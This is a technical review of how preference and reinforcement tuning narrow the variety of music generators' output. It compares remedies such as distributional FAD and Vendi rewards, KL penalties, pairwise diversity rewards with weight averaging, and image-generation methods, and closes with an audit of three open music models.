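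### What listeners preferred

Listeners generally prefer the tuned music despite the drift. For *MR-FlowDPO*, annotators compared clips from 100 prompts, with five judgements per pair. The tuned 400-million-parameter model's win rate against its base model exceeded its loss rate by 25 percentage points overall and by 20 for musicality, defined as how pleasing, interesting and creative a clip was. By the same measure, the larger tuned model led its base model by 17 points overall and 43 for audio quality, but by only 2 for fit to the prompt, well within the margin of error. Both models had drifted considerably by FAD, so a worse FAD does not mean that listeners will like the music less.

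On average, listeners preferred the smaller model in all 17 named genres, but its lead exceeded the margin of error in only eight, including funk, jazz and ambient. The lead was close to zero for classical music. If tuning had replaced every genre with the same glossy pop, listeners would probably have objected in at least some of them.

Wang and colleagues ran a smaller test of their best model, which used Qwen3-Omni as judge. Seven listeners preferred it to the base model in 36 of 52 comparisons (69%, with a 95% interval from 48 to 89%). They did not test the Qwen2-Audio versions, so it is unknown whether listeners would accept those versions' worse fit to the prompt in exchange for the polish. Kim and colleagues report no listening test of their selected or tuned clips, so their gains in reward are meaningful only if TuneJury's scores are accurate.

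None of these tests could reveal that a model's clips sound alike. A listener who hears one tuned clip and one base clip for each prompt may prefer the tuned clip every time, even if all the tuned clips share the same mix and ending. To detect that, listeners would have to compare whole sets of clips. The experiments here measure drift in several models and a loss of fit to the prompt in a few. When their authors call tuned music generic or a tuned model narrower, they are inferring a loss of variety. Bai and colleagues did measure such a loss in their work on DRAGON, using the Vendi score.

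## Rewards that score a whole set of clips

An instance-level reward scores each clip on its own, so if a generator makes the same folk song 40 times, every copy gets the score it would get alone. A distributional reward scores the 40 clips together, so it can be lower when they are alike. Bai and colleagues, at Adobe Research and the University of California, Berkeley, built DRAGON to tune a text-to-music diffusion model on either kind of reward. They also measured variety in the generated audio after tuning on each reward, and their experiments are the best available evidence on how the choice of reward affects it.

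### Credit within a set

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each output, but a measure of variety gives one score for a whole set of 40 clips. If every clip received that score as its reward, repeated clips would be rewarded as much as unusual ones. GRPO subtracts the group's mean score from each clip's score, so every result would be zero and the group would provide no training signal.

A clip's contribution to a set's variety depends on the other clips, so it can't be calculated from that clip alone, as it could if the set's score were just the average of its clips' scores. With two candidate clips for each of 40 prompts, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to choose one clip per prompt. Bai and colleagues consider it impractical to calculate each clip's exact contribution for every training batch, so they use a shortcut.

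### Swapping clips between two batches

Each training step in DRAGON has four parts:

1. The model generates two clips for each of 40 prompts, starting from different noise, and the program puts one clip from each pair into each of two batches.
2. The program scores both batches. The better one becomes the positive set and the other the negative set.
3. The program goes through the pairs in order. It swaps the two clips, scores the positive set again, and keeps the swap only if the score has risen.
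4. Training moves the model towards the positive set and away from the negative one.

This takes 42 scores instead of a trillion, and the positive set never ends up worse than the better of the two original batches.

Suppose there are only three prompts, the clips differ only in their lead instrument, and the reward is the Vendi score, with a similarity of 1 between clips with the same instrument and 0 otherwise:

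| Positive set | Folk song | Techno track | Film theme | Vendi score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First batch | piano | piano | guitar | 1.89 | starts as positive set |
| Second batch, for comparison | strings | strings | strings | 1 | starts as negative set |
| After swapping the folk songs | strings | piano | guitar | 3 | keep |
| After swapping the techno tracks | strings | strings | guitar | 1.89 | undo |
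| After swapping the film themes | strings | piano | strings | 1.89 | undo |

The positive set contains strings, piano and guitar, and the negative set contains piano, strings and strings. Training then makes strings more likely for the folk prompt and less likely for the other two prompts.

The result is partly arbitrary. If the program had started with the techno pair, it would have kept that swap and reached an equally varied set, with the opposite labels for the folk and techno clips. These arbitrary choices should average out over many batches, but they make the training signal noisier.

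Bai and colleagues also tested the swapping step without training. They took 2,185 pairs of finished clips, one from the base model and one from a tuned model, and chose one clip from each pair. The two original sets had FADs of 0.106 and 0.116. Choosing whichever clip was individually closer to the reference lowered the FAD to 0.092, while swapping lowered it to 0.074. Swapping is therefore a good way to improve a set, at least when the set is large.

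For the fourth part, the program adds noise to a clip x and has both the base model and the tuned model remove it. Let A(x) be the base model's squared error minus the tuned model's, which is positive if the tuned model reconstructs the clip better. The DPO version maximizes

σ( β · [ A(x⁺) − A(x⁻) ] )

where x⁺ and x⁻ are the positive and negative clips for one prompt. Most of the experiments use Kahneman–Tversky optimization (KTO) instead, which compares A(x) with an average over the batch, so it does not need pairs. Neither method needs the derivative of the reward, so any score that a program can compute will do. About a tenth of the training clips come from the base model, to keep the tuned model from straying too far.

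In this design, two clips from the same prompt always go into opposite sets, so the reward never compares them. Even a variety reward therefore promotes diversity only across prompts, which is a limitation for the ten sad folk songs.

### The rewards and the test

The base model makes 32-second instrumental clips. Bai and colleagues trained it on 3,600 hours of licensed instrumental music with synthetic captions, and then tuned it with 20 rewards. The rewards are of five kinds:

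| Scores | Compared with | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| One clip | Nothing | Aesthetics, a prediction of human ratings |
| One clip | Its prompt | CLAP score |
| One clip | A collection | Per-song FAD |
| A set of clips | A collection | Full-dataset FAD |
| A set of clips | Nothing | Vendi score |

The researchers trained their own aesthetics predictor on 1,676 clips, mostly generated, that 63 people had rated from 1 to 5. On held-out clips, its predictions had a correlation of 0.58 with the ratings.

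Both kinds of FAD come in eight versions. Four use music as the reference, either the licensed collection or Song Describer, a public set of captioned recordings. Their embeddings come from either CLAP or the autoencoder that compresses audio for the generator. The other four use text as the reference, which CLAP allows in place of recordings: captions from either collection, prompts written by users, or prompts written by a language model.

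The 2,185 test prompts include 800 held-out captions from the licensed collection, 585 captions from Song Describer and 800 prompts from users. Every model starts from the same noise for a given prompt. The win rate is the share of prompts for which the tuned model's clip scores higher than the base model's. For distributional rewards, it is the share of 1,000 random subsets of 40 clips in which the tuned model scores higher.

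Tuning mostly raised the reward it targeted. Bai and colleagues report an average win rate of about 81%. They state an average of 81.4% for the eight per-song FAD runs, but the results in their main table average 75%.

### Per-song and full-dataset FAD

Per-song FAD divides one generated clip into short excerpts, embeds them, and compares the mean and covariance of the embeddings with those of the whole reference collection. Full-dataset FAD pools the excerpts from all the generated clips before making the comparison, so only it is a distributional reward. Per-song FAD is an instance-level reward, even though it uses a reference collection, and it pulls every clip towards the same target.

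Suppose an embedding consists of one number, and the reference collection contains equal numbers of soft songs, at −1 throughout, and loud songs, at +1 throughout. Its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. By the one-dimensional FAD formula, three generators would score as follows:

| Generator | Average per-song FAD | Full-dataset FAD |
|---|---|---|
| Half soft songs, half loud songs | 2 | 0 |
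| Every song at medium loudness throughout | 1 | 1 |
| Every song half soft, half loud | 0 | 0 |

The first generator reproduces the collection exactly and gets the worst per-song FAD. A generator that returned the same medium-loud song every time would score better, and one that returned the same song with a soft half and a loud half would get a perfect score. Full-dataset FAD penalizes the medium-loud generator but gives the other two the same score, because it pools variation within songs with variation between them. It therefore detects a loss of variety better than per-song FAD does, but still misses some cases.

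### What tuning did to variety

On average, the Vendi score fell by 17.7% after tuning on per-song FAD and by only 3.2% after tuning on full-dataset FAD. These are the figures in the text of the paper. The scores listed in its appendix give averages of 18.4% and 1.8%, so the contrast may be slightly larger. The appendix also has results for individual runs, including the aesthetics-only run, for which the text gives no figure. Both FADs in this table measure distance from the licensed music:

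| Tuned on | Vendi score | Aesthetics win rate | FAD, CLAP | FAD, autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (base model) | 12.23 | – | 0.107 | 7.47 |
| Aesthetics, KTO | 10.78 | 85% | 0.129 | 8.40 |
| Aesthetics, DPO | 9.65 | 89% | 0.118 | 8.97 |
| CLAP score | 9.51 | 69% | 0.125 | 6.22 |
| Per-song FAD, autoencoder, licensed music | 7.06 | 78% | 0.135 | 6.76 |
| Full-dataset FAD, autoencoder, licensed music | 11.67 | 51% | 0.128 | 6.66 |
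| Full-dataset FAD, CLAP, licensed music | 11.39 | 58% | 0.108 | 7.05 |
| Full-dataset FAD, CLAP, licensed captions | 12.48 | 69% | 0.134 | 6.14 |
| Vendi score | 17.23 | 21% | 0.546 | 39.05 |
| Vendi score and aesthetics in turn | 13.62 | 52% | 0.224 | 14.29 |

Tuning an audio generator on predicted human ratings of aesthetics alone cut its Vendi score, which measured diversity across prompts, by 12% with KTO and by 21% with DPO. Most of the experiments on polish lack such a measurement. DPO raised the average predicted rating only slightly more than KTO did, but lost nearly twice as much diversity.

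The loss is moderate compared with the effect of sampling in fewer steps. When the untuned base model removed the noise in 10 steps instead of 40, its Vendi score fell 29%, to 8.70.

The run tuned on per-song FAD, using the autoencoder and licensed music, lost the most variety, 42%. Yet its output moved closer to the licensed music as measured by full-dataset FAD with the same autoencoder, which fell from 7.47 to 6.76. Tuning on full-dataset FAD with the same autoencoder and music reduced variety by only 5%.

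That comparison overstates the advantage of distributional rewards, because the model tuned on full-dataset FAD improved much less on the measure it was tuned for. In the two matched runs, the per-song distance nearly halved, from 30.8 to 16.3, while the full-dataset distance fell by 8%. A model that barely changes will keep its variety under any reward. Bai and colleagues point out that the base model already had a good full-dataset FAD, since imitation training had moved its output towards the licensed music.

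A fairer comparison is between two runs that improved the music about equally. One was tuned on the CLAP score, which compares each clip with its own caption. The other was tuned on full-dataset FAD with licensed captions, which compares the set of clips with the set of captions. Both runs beat the base model on aesthetics for about 69% of prompts, and their final CLAP scores were almost the same, at 0.317 and 0.313. But tuning on the CLAP score cut variety by 22%, while tuning on FAD raised it by 2%. This is the paper's strongest evidence that a distributional reward can preserve variety with little loss of quality, although each reward was tested in only one training run.

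Tuning directly on the Vendi score raised it by 40.84% but badly damaged the music. The CLAP score fell by more than half, from 0.300 to 0.142, and both distances from the licensed music increased greatly.

Bai and colleagues therefore tried a mixture, choosing either the Vendi score or aesthetics at random for each training step. The Vendi score rose by 11%, but aesthetics improved very little. The tuned model won on aesthetics for 52.1% of prompts, which is barely distinguishable from a tie even with 2,185 prompts, and its average predicted rating rose only about 8% as much as it did when KTO was used on aesthetics alone. Its CLAP score fell slightly and its FAD doubled, so some of the added variety may be faults. Bai and colleagues describe the result as diverse, high-quality music, but it would be more accurate to say that the mixture added variety without lowering predicted quality.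 The demo page for DRAGON has no clips from either model tuned on the Vendi score, so readers can't judge by ear.

### What the listening test covered

Twenty-one raters compared clips from two tuned models with base-model clips for the same prompts, judging 20 pairs per tuned model. They heard five-second excerpts at equal loudness and chose the one with better overall quality. The model tuned on aesthetics won 60.2% of its comparisons, and the model tuned on per-song FAD with the autoencoder and licensed music won 61.0%. With 420 votes for each model, both results are clearly better than chance.

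The aesthetics model did worse by only three votes. Bai and colleagues suggest that it overfitted its predictor, but the difference is far too small to need an explanation. The per-song model's result is more interesting, because it did as well without using any human ratings in tuning.

Neither of these rewards is distributional, however. The test included no model tuned on full-dataset FAD or the Vendi score, so it provides no evidence that listeners like the results of distributional rewards. The narrowly preferred model was also the one that had lost 42% of its variety, which the raters could not have noticed because they compared only single pairs of clips.

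### Variety up to the level of the reference

Like the discriminator in the chord experiments, a reward based on full-dataset FAD favours only the variety of its reference collection. *Learning to Generate in the Right Order* (2026), on image generation, provides a formula that makes this clear. It scores each image by how much a slightly larger share of such images would reduce the Fréchet distance. In one dimension, for an output at distance u from the generated mean, the reward is

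r(u) = −2(μ_g − μ_r)u − (1 − σ_r/σ_g)(u² − σ_g²)

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations, and g and r mark the generated and reference sets. Suppose the means are equal, the reference has a standard deviation of 1 and the generated set has 0.5. The reward is then u² − 0.25. A typical output at the mean gets −0.25, while an unusual one at a distance of 1 gets +0.75, so training spreads the outputs out. Once the two standard deviations are equal, every output gets zero. If the generated set is more varied than the reference, the sign reverses and unusual outputs lose reward.

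DRAGON's reference music is either licensed instrumental recordings or the instrumental part of Song Describer. A reward based on either collection would not encourage music from traditions missing from it, and could discourage such music. A broader collection would help, but someone would still have to decide what to include and in what proportions.

### Gains that do not carry over

Tuning that improved the score under one embedding or reference set often worsened it under another. After tuning on full-dataset FAD with the autoencoder and licensed music, the model was closer to that music than the base model was in 70.5% of random subsets. When measured with CLAP against the same music, it was closer in only 1.0%. A model tuned with CLAP towards Song Describer was closer than the base model in 83.2% of subsets on that same measure, but in 0.0% when measured with the autoencoder against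 either Song Describer or the licensed music.

A win rate near zero means the loss is consistent, but not necessarily large. In the first case, the average CLAP distance over those subsets rose by about 12%. In the second, the autoencoder distance from the licensed music rose by about 76%, a substantial drift. Bai and colleagues suggest that imitating one collection may move a model away from others. They also blame a mismatch in the Song Describer runs, whose training prompts came from the licensed collection.

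The Vendi results have not had even this kind of check. Bai and colleagues used CLAP embeddings both to reward variety and to measure it, so part of the 40.84% gain may be specific to CLAP.

### Forty clips at a time

DRAGON uses 40 clips to estimate the variety of everything the model can make. Gui and colleagues showed that small samples inflate FAD. Here, the base model's distance from the licensed music, measured with CLAP, averages 0.214 over subsets of 40 clips, twice the 0.107 measured over all 2,185 clips.

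This affects one of the main results. After tuning on exactly this distance, the average over subsets of 40 clips improved from 0.214 to 0.207, and the tuned model had the lower distance in 73.6% of subsets. On the full set, the distance rose from 0.107 to 0.108. Tuning therefore brought small batches closer to the reference, but not the output as a whole. Some other versions improved on the full set, including the run with licensed captions, where the target distance fell from 0.901 to 0.884.

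Small batches cause the most trouble for rare music. A style that should make up 1% of the output will be missing from about two-thirds of batches of 40. When it does appear, even one clip is 2.5% of the batch, so a reward for matching the reference may count the style as too common.

### Follow-up work in 2026

The main follow-ups concern images, where the equivalent of FAD is the Fréchet inception distance (FID). Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Visual Generative Models via Distribution-wise Rewards*, address the problem of small batches by keeping a set of 5,000 generated images. They replace 50 at a time, compute the FID of the updated set, and use the result as a shared reward for the 50 new images. This improved FID from 8.30 to 5.77, whereas tuning on a preference reward that scores each image separately worsened it to 34.26 and made the images visibly repetitive. Unlike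 many of DRAGON's gains, the improvement carried over to a second embedding network.

With a set of 7,500 images, training was unstable and the results were worse than with smaller sets. Li and colleagues explain that 50 new images make too little difference to a set that large, so the reward becomes noisy again. The gains grew steadily when the model added fresh noise at each step, as it did in training, but stalled with the deterministic sampler that people normally use.

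In *Policy-based Tuning of Autoregressive Image Models with Instance- and Distribution-Level Rewards*, Baran, Kandemir and Cinbis (2026) credit each image with the FID of the set without it minus the FID of the set with it. They compute FID from a running average over many batches to reduce noise. The same idea works for the Vendi score. In the first batch of the earlier example (piano, piano and guitar), removing the guitar clip lowers the score from 1.89 to 1, so its credit is 0.89. Removing one of the piano clips raises the score to 2, so each piano clip's credit is −0.11.

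They combined this reward with two instance-level rewards and tuned three sizes of an image generator. FID improved for all three. Recall, the share of real images that lie close to a generated one, stayed the same for the two larger models but fell from 0.61 to 0.54 for the smallest. Evidently, a distributional reward does not guarantee variety when it is combined with rewards that conflict with it.

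*T-DIG* (2026) avoids the problem of assigning credit. A language model expands one request into a set of more detailed prompts, and an image generator turns them into pictures. Because the set of prompts is a single output, ordinary GRPO can reward the language model for the variety of the pictures. Unlike DRAGON, this method targets the variety of responses to one request.

Kawata, Oko and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Distributional Optimization for Provable Alignment of Diffusion Models*, optimize the whole distribution of outputs directly and prove that their method converges. Anyone applying it to music would still have to choose which distribution to aim for.

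No comparable follow-up seems to exist for music. *MR-FlowDPO* and the competition entry by Kim and colleagues returned to scoring clips one at a time. The most similar method is the discriminator in the GAPT chord experiments, which also scores one sequence at a time but lowers the reward for a sequence as the agent plays it more often.

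## Penalties, diversity bonuses and other ways to keep variety

### The KL penalty in practice

Most tuning runs include one safeguard against lost variety, the KL penalty. Developers set its strength, β, before training and rarely explain the value. Liu and Tang used 0.04 for their rule-following tunes, as did Jonason and colleagues for piano music. When Liu and Tang varied their settings one at a time, changing β moved the share of outputs that obeyed every rule by 6 percentage points, while changing the learning rate moved it by 27. These figures don't measure variety, but they suggest that β has little influence over a run of 300 updates. The penalty starts at zero and grows only as the model moves away from the base model, so in a short run the learning rate largely determines how far the model moves.

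The penalty also doesn't measure variety. Suppose that 90% of a base model's folk songs have strings. If tuning removes the other 10%, the KL divergence is 0.11. If tuning makes songs with and without strings equally common, the divergence is 0.51. The penalty is therefore nearly five times as large for evening out the two styles as for eliminating the rarer one. It preserves what the base model already does, so it discourages tuning that would fill the base model's gaps.

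The penalty protects variety even less when training has several stages. Cideron and colleagues tuned MusicLM for 20,000 steps on automatic scores and then for 1,000 steps on users' votes. In the second stage, they measured the penalty from the model the first stage produced, so it did not penalize variety already lost. In theory, if every stage uses the same reward and reaches its optimum, ten stages at β = 1, each measured from the model before it, give the same result as one stage at β = 0.1. In the example with four styles of folk song, that would take the share of string ballads from 40% to 85%, even though each stage looks mild on its own.

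A similar problem arises when developers compress a diffusion model to run in only a few steps. In *Distribution Matching Distillation Meets Reinforcement Learning*, which studies image models, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) call the compressed model an "impoverished anchor" because compression has already removed some kinds of output. They therefore kept pulling the model towards the original many-step model during tuning. When they tuned only after compression, the training reward rose the most, but the score for following prompts collapsed. When they compressed and tuned the model together, both improved. The comparison did not measure variety directly, but it is relevant to music because Modrzejewski and colleagues list this kind of compression among the methods that made real-time music generation possible.

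### Stopping early

Stopping early and lowering the learning rate both limit how far a model moves, and both give up some reward. The clearest musical example is the piano model that pleased listeners after 200 rounds but repeated itself after 1,000, although no one measured how much variety the shorter run had kept.

To choose when to stop training, a developer would have to generate, at regular intervals, several clips for each of a fixed set of prompts and measure their diversity. These checks would need to begin early, because in one experiment on MusicLM, described below, most of the loss of within-prompt diversity came in the first 1,000 of 5,000 steps.

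Developers can also leave part of the adjustment until sampling. In their competition entry, Kim and colleagues gave the generator each clip's reward as an input during training and sometimes left it blank. The generator can then compare its predictions with and without a high reward and exaggerate the difference, as classifier-free guidance does with a prompt. A user could turn this guidance down without retraining the model, but strong guidance may not preserve much variety, because guidance itself usually reduces it. Kim and colleagues do not explain why the method works for rewards beyond the range seen in training or determine when it fails.

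### Rewarding different clips from one prompt

*Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* (Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues, 2025) seems to describe the first attempt to reward a music generator for making different clips from the same prompt. The experiments started from MusicRL-R, the version of MusicLM tuned on automatic scores, so they show how to add variety to a model that preference tuning has already changed.

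Their first concern was guidance. For each token, the guided model makes one prediction from the user's prompt and another from a negative prompt, "Bad audio quality." It then combines the two sets of scores:

guided score = γ · (score with prompt) + (1 − γ) · (score with negative prompt)

Suppose the prompt gives strings a 73% chance and piano 27%, and the negative prompt favours neither. At γ = 3, the setting used in most of the experiments, guidance cubes the odds and raises the chance of strings to 95%. The average dissimilarity between clips from the same prompt fell from about 0.5 without guidance to 0.37 at γ = 3 and 0.3 at γ = 7, while predicted quality peaked at γ = 3. Guidance also doubles the computation, because every token needs two predictions.

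To avoid that extra computation, the researchers distilled the guided model by training an unguided copy to imitate it. The copy generates clips, and training moves its probabilities for each token towards the guided model's. The copy matched the guided model's quality with half the computation, but it became equally repetitive.

They therefore added a diversity reward. For each prompt the copy generates two clips, y₁ and y₂, and receives

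1 − cos( E(y₁), E(y₂) )

where E is a clip's embedding. If a model makes string ballads 90% of the time and piano songs 10% of the time, and the two kinds have nothing in common, a ballad earns 0.1 on average and a piano song 0.9. Common clips earn less because they usually meet a clip like themselves. This gives every clip its own training signal without the swapping procedure that Bai and colleagues needed, and it compares clips from the same prompt, which their method never does. Larger groups did not help. With 128 clips per batch in every run, groups of four or eight produced less diversity than pairs.

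The embedding comes from a network trained to tell whether two four-second excerpts belong to the same recording. The researchers altered the tempo and pitch of excerpts during training, which probably taught the network to ignore such changes. If so, two performances of one song at different speeds or in different keys would earn little reward.

### A dial made from two models

The researchers multiplied the diversity reward by a weight of 0, 5, 10 or 15 before adding it to the imitation objective. A higher weight produced more varied but somewhat weaker clips. Training a new model for every desired balance would be expensive, so they trained one with a weight of 0 and one with a weight of 15, then averaged their parameters:

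θ = (1 − λ) · θ_quality + λ · θ_diversity

Here θ stands for all the numbers that training adjusts, and λ, which ranges from 0 to 1, sets the mix of the two models. Averaging two networks usually produces a poor one, but these two started from the same model and remained compatible. As λ rose, diversity increased roughly in proportion, while predicted quality stayed above a straight line between the two models' scores. The halfway model beat models trained directly at intermediate weights, and an average of all four models did slightly better still.

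A developer needs only two training runs to get the whole range, and the averaged model takes no more computation than an unguided one. For developers who can do only one training run, averaging the distilled model with MusicRL-R also gave a better balance than guidance.

### What listeners heard

The listening test included the comparison that most studies of tuned audio omit. For diversity, raters heard two pairs of clips made from the same prompt by different models and judged which pair was more varied. Three raters judged each of 50 prompts. A separate test compared single clips for quality. In this table, a tie counts as half a win, and the Vendi score covers eight clips per prompt:

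| Version | Vendi score | Quality wins against guided model | Diversity wins against guided model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MusicRL-R, no guidance | 2.40 | 32% | 78% |
| MusicRL-R, guided | 1.93 | – | – |
| Distilled, no diversity reward | 1.95 | 50% | 48% |
| Distilled, diversity weight 15 | 2.91 | 41% | 73% |
| Average of the two distilled models | 2.35 | 51% | 57% |

The averaged model matched the guided one in quality and was more varied by a small but statistically significant margin. This is the best evidence in music that a diversity reward produces variety that people can hear.

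The Vendi scores exaggerate the gain, however. The averaged model scored almost the same as unguided MusicRL-R, but listeners comparing the two directly found MusicRL-R more varied 72% of the time. The model with weight 15 scored well above MusicRL-R, but listeners rated the two equally varied. The scores rely on the same embedding as the reward, so training raised them more than it raised actual variety. Cideron and colleagues recognized this over-optimization in the model with weight 15, which sometimes added excessive background drums. They suggest learning an embedding from human judgements of similarity, or using separate rewards for voice, key and tempo and averaging the resulting models.

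The added variety also weakened the fit to the prompt. As the weight increased, the MuLan score for text fit fell, while predicted user preference barely changed. Requests for an opera singer sometimes produced unusual instruments such as drums. CLAP scores did not reflect this weaker fit. FAD against MusicCaps rose from 4.36 for the distilled model to 6.44 with weight 15, although the paper's text describes FAD as falling when diversity increases.

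The experiment is also evidence against a simpler remedy, rewarding a model for spreading its probability over more tokens. The model with weight 15 was as predictable token by token as the guided model, yet listeners found its music much more varied. A small bonus of this kind failed to prevent narrowing in the chord experiments in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction*.

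### Evidence from image generators

Image researchers have tested more remedies, and they often measure variety and reward in the same run. In *Beyond the Dirac Delta*, Liu and colleagues compared GRPO with and without a KL penalty and with their own method, DRIFT. These are the results for one image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.5, tuned on a model of human preferences. DreamSim is an average distance between images based on a network's estimate of how similar they look:

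| Version | DreamSim diversity | Vendi score | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 79.0 | 0.27 |
| GRPO, no penalty | 0.38 | 36.9 | 0.59 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 43.7 | 0.55 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 44.9 | 0.92 |

The penalty, which is the standard safeguard, recovered only about a sixth of the lost Vendi score here and 8% on a newer generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5. A larger β would presumably have preserved more variety but lowered the reward.

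DRIFT changes three parts of training. First, it generates twice as many images as it needs for each prompt and trains only on a cluster of similar ones. This removes images with extreme rewards, which would otherwise pull the model sharply in one direction. Second, it adds noise to the embedding of the prompt, mostly early in the generation of each image. The noise increased variety when the researchers used it in training, but not when they used it only in testing. Third, it rewards each image for being unlike the others made from the same prompt. The researchers cap this bonus because broken images would also earn it.

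Liu and colleagues present a theorem that the bonus does not change which model is optimal. This is hard to accept, because their own formula makes the bonus for a finished image proportional to how much it differs from the rest of the group, so adding it to the reward changes which images score highest. A remedy has to change which outputs score highest to remove the cause of the collapse rather than only slow it.

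DRIFT improves the balance between reward and variety, but some variety is still lost. It recovered half of the lost DreamSim diversity, which it rewards directly, but only about a fifth of the lost Vendi score. It also needs more computation to generate and compare the additional images.

A related method, DiverseGRPO, clusters the images generated from one prompt and gives each image a bonus of λ divided by the size of its cluster, where λ is a constant. If it were applied to eight folk songs and grouped them into six string ballads and two piano songs, each ballad would get λ/6 and each piano song λ/2. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that the method raised the Vendi score of images by 13 to 18% at equal quality.

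Under *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (2026), a model should produce each output in proportion to its reward, instead of seeking the highest average reward. Equally good outputs would then be equally common, which no KL penalty can achieve if the base model favours one of them. But proportional sampling is not very selective. If one treats the four styles of folk song as single outcomes, with rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, their shares become 36%, 27%, 27% and 9%. The effective number of styles stays at 3.6, but the average reward also stays at the base model's 0.64. To raise it, a developer would have to exaggerate the differences in reward, which brings back some of the narrowing.

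Other image methods leave the tuning objective unchanged. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) corrects biases in the reward model and reports gains in both preference scores and diversity. *ReNFT* (2026) repairs a model after it has collapsed, recovering variety among 12 images per prompt while retaining the reward. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) optimizes the starting noise. After optimization for an aesthetic reward, the images from one prompt kept 99.2% of their diversity on one measure and 99.7% on another. This method would be worth testing on audio generators that also start from noise.

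### Little use in music so far

No music system seems to have adopted these group bonuses, and no later music study seems to have repeated the experiment with pairs of clips. Adding a diversity bonus would be technically easy. *Resonate* already adapts the GRPO method for flow models from images to sound and generates several clips for each prompt, so the bonus would need only an embedding and a rule for comparing the clips. The harder part is choosing an embedding that matches what listeners hear, as the background drums showed.

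Developers of song generators have focused on goals other than variety. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes separate reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and fit to the prompt, all trained on human preferences, but none for variety.

Liu and Tang rewarded contrast within a piece. When a prompt asked for a form such as AABA, part of the reward depended on the B section differing from the A sections. In one set of runs, 15 of 120 tunes still had four identical sections. That number rose to 74 when the researchers removed the bonus for obeying every rule, and to 65 when they made the bonus larger. Rewarding contrast can evidently work, but in those runs it was sensitive to how the other rewards were set.

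### Rewording prompts and choosing candidates

A user who cannot retrain a model can still vary the prompt. *VidTune* automates this for video soundtracks. A language model writes six short additions that don't contradict the user's prompt. For "piano solo", it might add "meditative ambient" or "jazz swing", but not a guitar. The system generates a track for each version and shows the user four of the six tracks.

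As described earlier, rewording short prompts increased variety on one of two measures. The other measure, the average distance between tracks, rose from 0.22 to 0.29, just short of statistical significance. Rewording is useful for people who type "a sad folk song" and want ideas, but it can't restore what the model no longer produces. If tuning has given every style the same glossy mix, all six versions will probably have it.

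VidTune may also lose some of this variety when it chooses the four tracks, because it ranks candidates by how well they fit the scene and the user's earlier choices. A system could instead choose tracks that are unlike one another. In the folk song example at β = 0.1, four random clips would all be string ballads 53% of the time. Twenty clips would include a string ballad, a guitar song and a piano song 58% of the time, and the system could then show one of each. No study seems to have tested this with listeners.

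More candidates also take more time to hear. In the interviews that preceded VidTune, eight video creators used Suno for half an hour and made 15 tracks each on average. One wanted four or more options per request instead of two, but participants generally found that reviewing tracks was the bottleneck.

Songwriters can also start from something other than a text prompt. *AMUSE* (Kim, Lee and Donahue, 2025) describes an assistant that turns images, text or recordings into chord progressions. A general language model proposes the chords, and a second model, trained only on progressions written by people, filters out implausible ones. Ten songwriters felt its suggestions matched their goals better than those of an assistant that considered only the notes already written. Different images can lead to different chords, but a filter that favours probable progressions may also remove some good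 unusual ones.

### Tuning to individual tastes

A single reward averages over listeners, so another remedy is to tune separate models for people with different tastes. This would protect variety across the audience, even if each person's own model became narrower. It would need enough votes from every group, and no published music generator seems to have tried it. Weight averaging might reduce the training required, because a developer could train a few models for distinct tastes and mix them for each user. This is speculative, since the published experiment averaged models for quality and diversity, not for different listeners.

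VidTune uses a simpler method, averaging the CLAP embeddings of the tracks a user has chosen and favouring new tracks close to that average. This can repeat the averaging problem for a single user. Suppose a user has chosen a quiet piano piece and a loud techno track with unrelated embeddings. Each has a similarity of only 0.71 to the average, while a track halfway between them would score 1. The system would then rank the halfway track above music like either of the user's choices. Comparing each new track with the most similar earlier choice would avoid this.

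The remedies protect different kinds of variety, and few have had a direct test in music:

| Remedy | Variety it can protect | Evidence in music | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Within and across prompts, up to the base model's own variety | Long piano runs collapsed with and without it | Less reward; resistance to new kinds of music |
| Early stopping, lower learning rate | Within and across prompts | Visible repetition in piano music after 1,000 rounds; no diversity scores | Less reward; repeated checks |
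| Diversity reward for pairs, with weight averaging | Within-prompt | More varied than guided clips in 57% of comparisons, at equal quality | Two training runs; weaker fit to the prompt |
| Reward for a whole set | Across-prompt | Variety kept at similar predicted quality in one matched comparison | Noisy training signal; damaged music if variety is the only reward |
| Discriminator | Across-prompt | Chord variety back to 90% of the base model's | A second network; variety limited to its reference music |
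| Bonus for unusual outputs in a group | Within-prompt | None; gains in images | Extra comparisons, sometimes extra outputs |
| Optimized starting noise | Within-prompt | No test of variety; almost no loss in images | Additional optimization |
| Prompt expansion | Within one user request | Gain for short prompts on one of two measures, none for long prompts | A language model; extra tracks |
| Choosing unlike candidates | Within-prompt | No direct test | Many more clips to generate |
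| Tuning to individuals or groups | Across listeners | No tuned generator; one system ranks tracks by taste | Votes from every group; possibly less variety for each user |

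## What widely used generators produce, and why

The experiments so far tuned a model and compared it with an earlier version of itself. In an audit, researchers give a finished generator thousands of prompts and compare the output with human music. This shows what users get, but not which stage of development caused any differences.

### Three open models

*MADLIBS*, the audit by Keating and colleagues, covers three models with public weights: MusicGen Large, ACE-Step 1.5 and DiffRhythm 1.2. The researchers gave each model five kinds of prompt, 10,000 of each. One kind was an empty prompt. Another combined four moods, four styles and four instruments into 64 short requests, such as "tense lo-fi hip hop featuring acoustic guitar". The other three kinds filled sentence patterns from real captions with words from the same captions. The models ran at their default settings and made only instrumental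 clips, which lasted 30 seconds for MusicGen and 90 seconds for the other two.

| Source | Average CLAP distance between clips | Clips with any silence | Average longest silence per clip | CLAP similarity to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recordings | 0.61 | 7.2% | 135 ms | – |
| ACE-Step 1.5 | 0.33 | 9.1% | 37 ms | 0.245 |
| DiffRhythm 1.2 | 0.52 | 8.4% | 309 ms | 0.216 |
| MusicGen Large | 0.42 | 0.3% | 0.35 ms | 0.163 |

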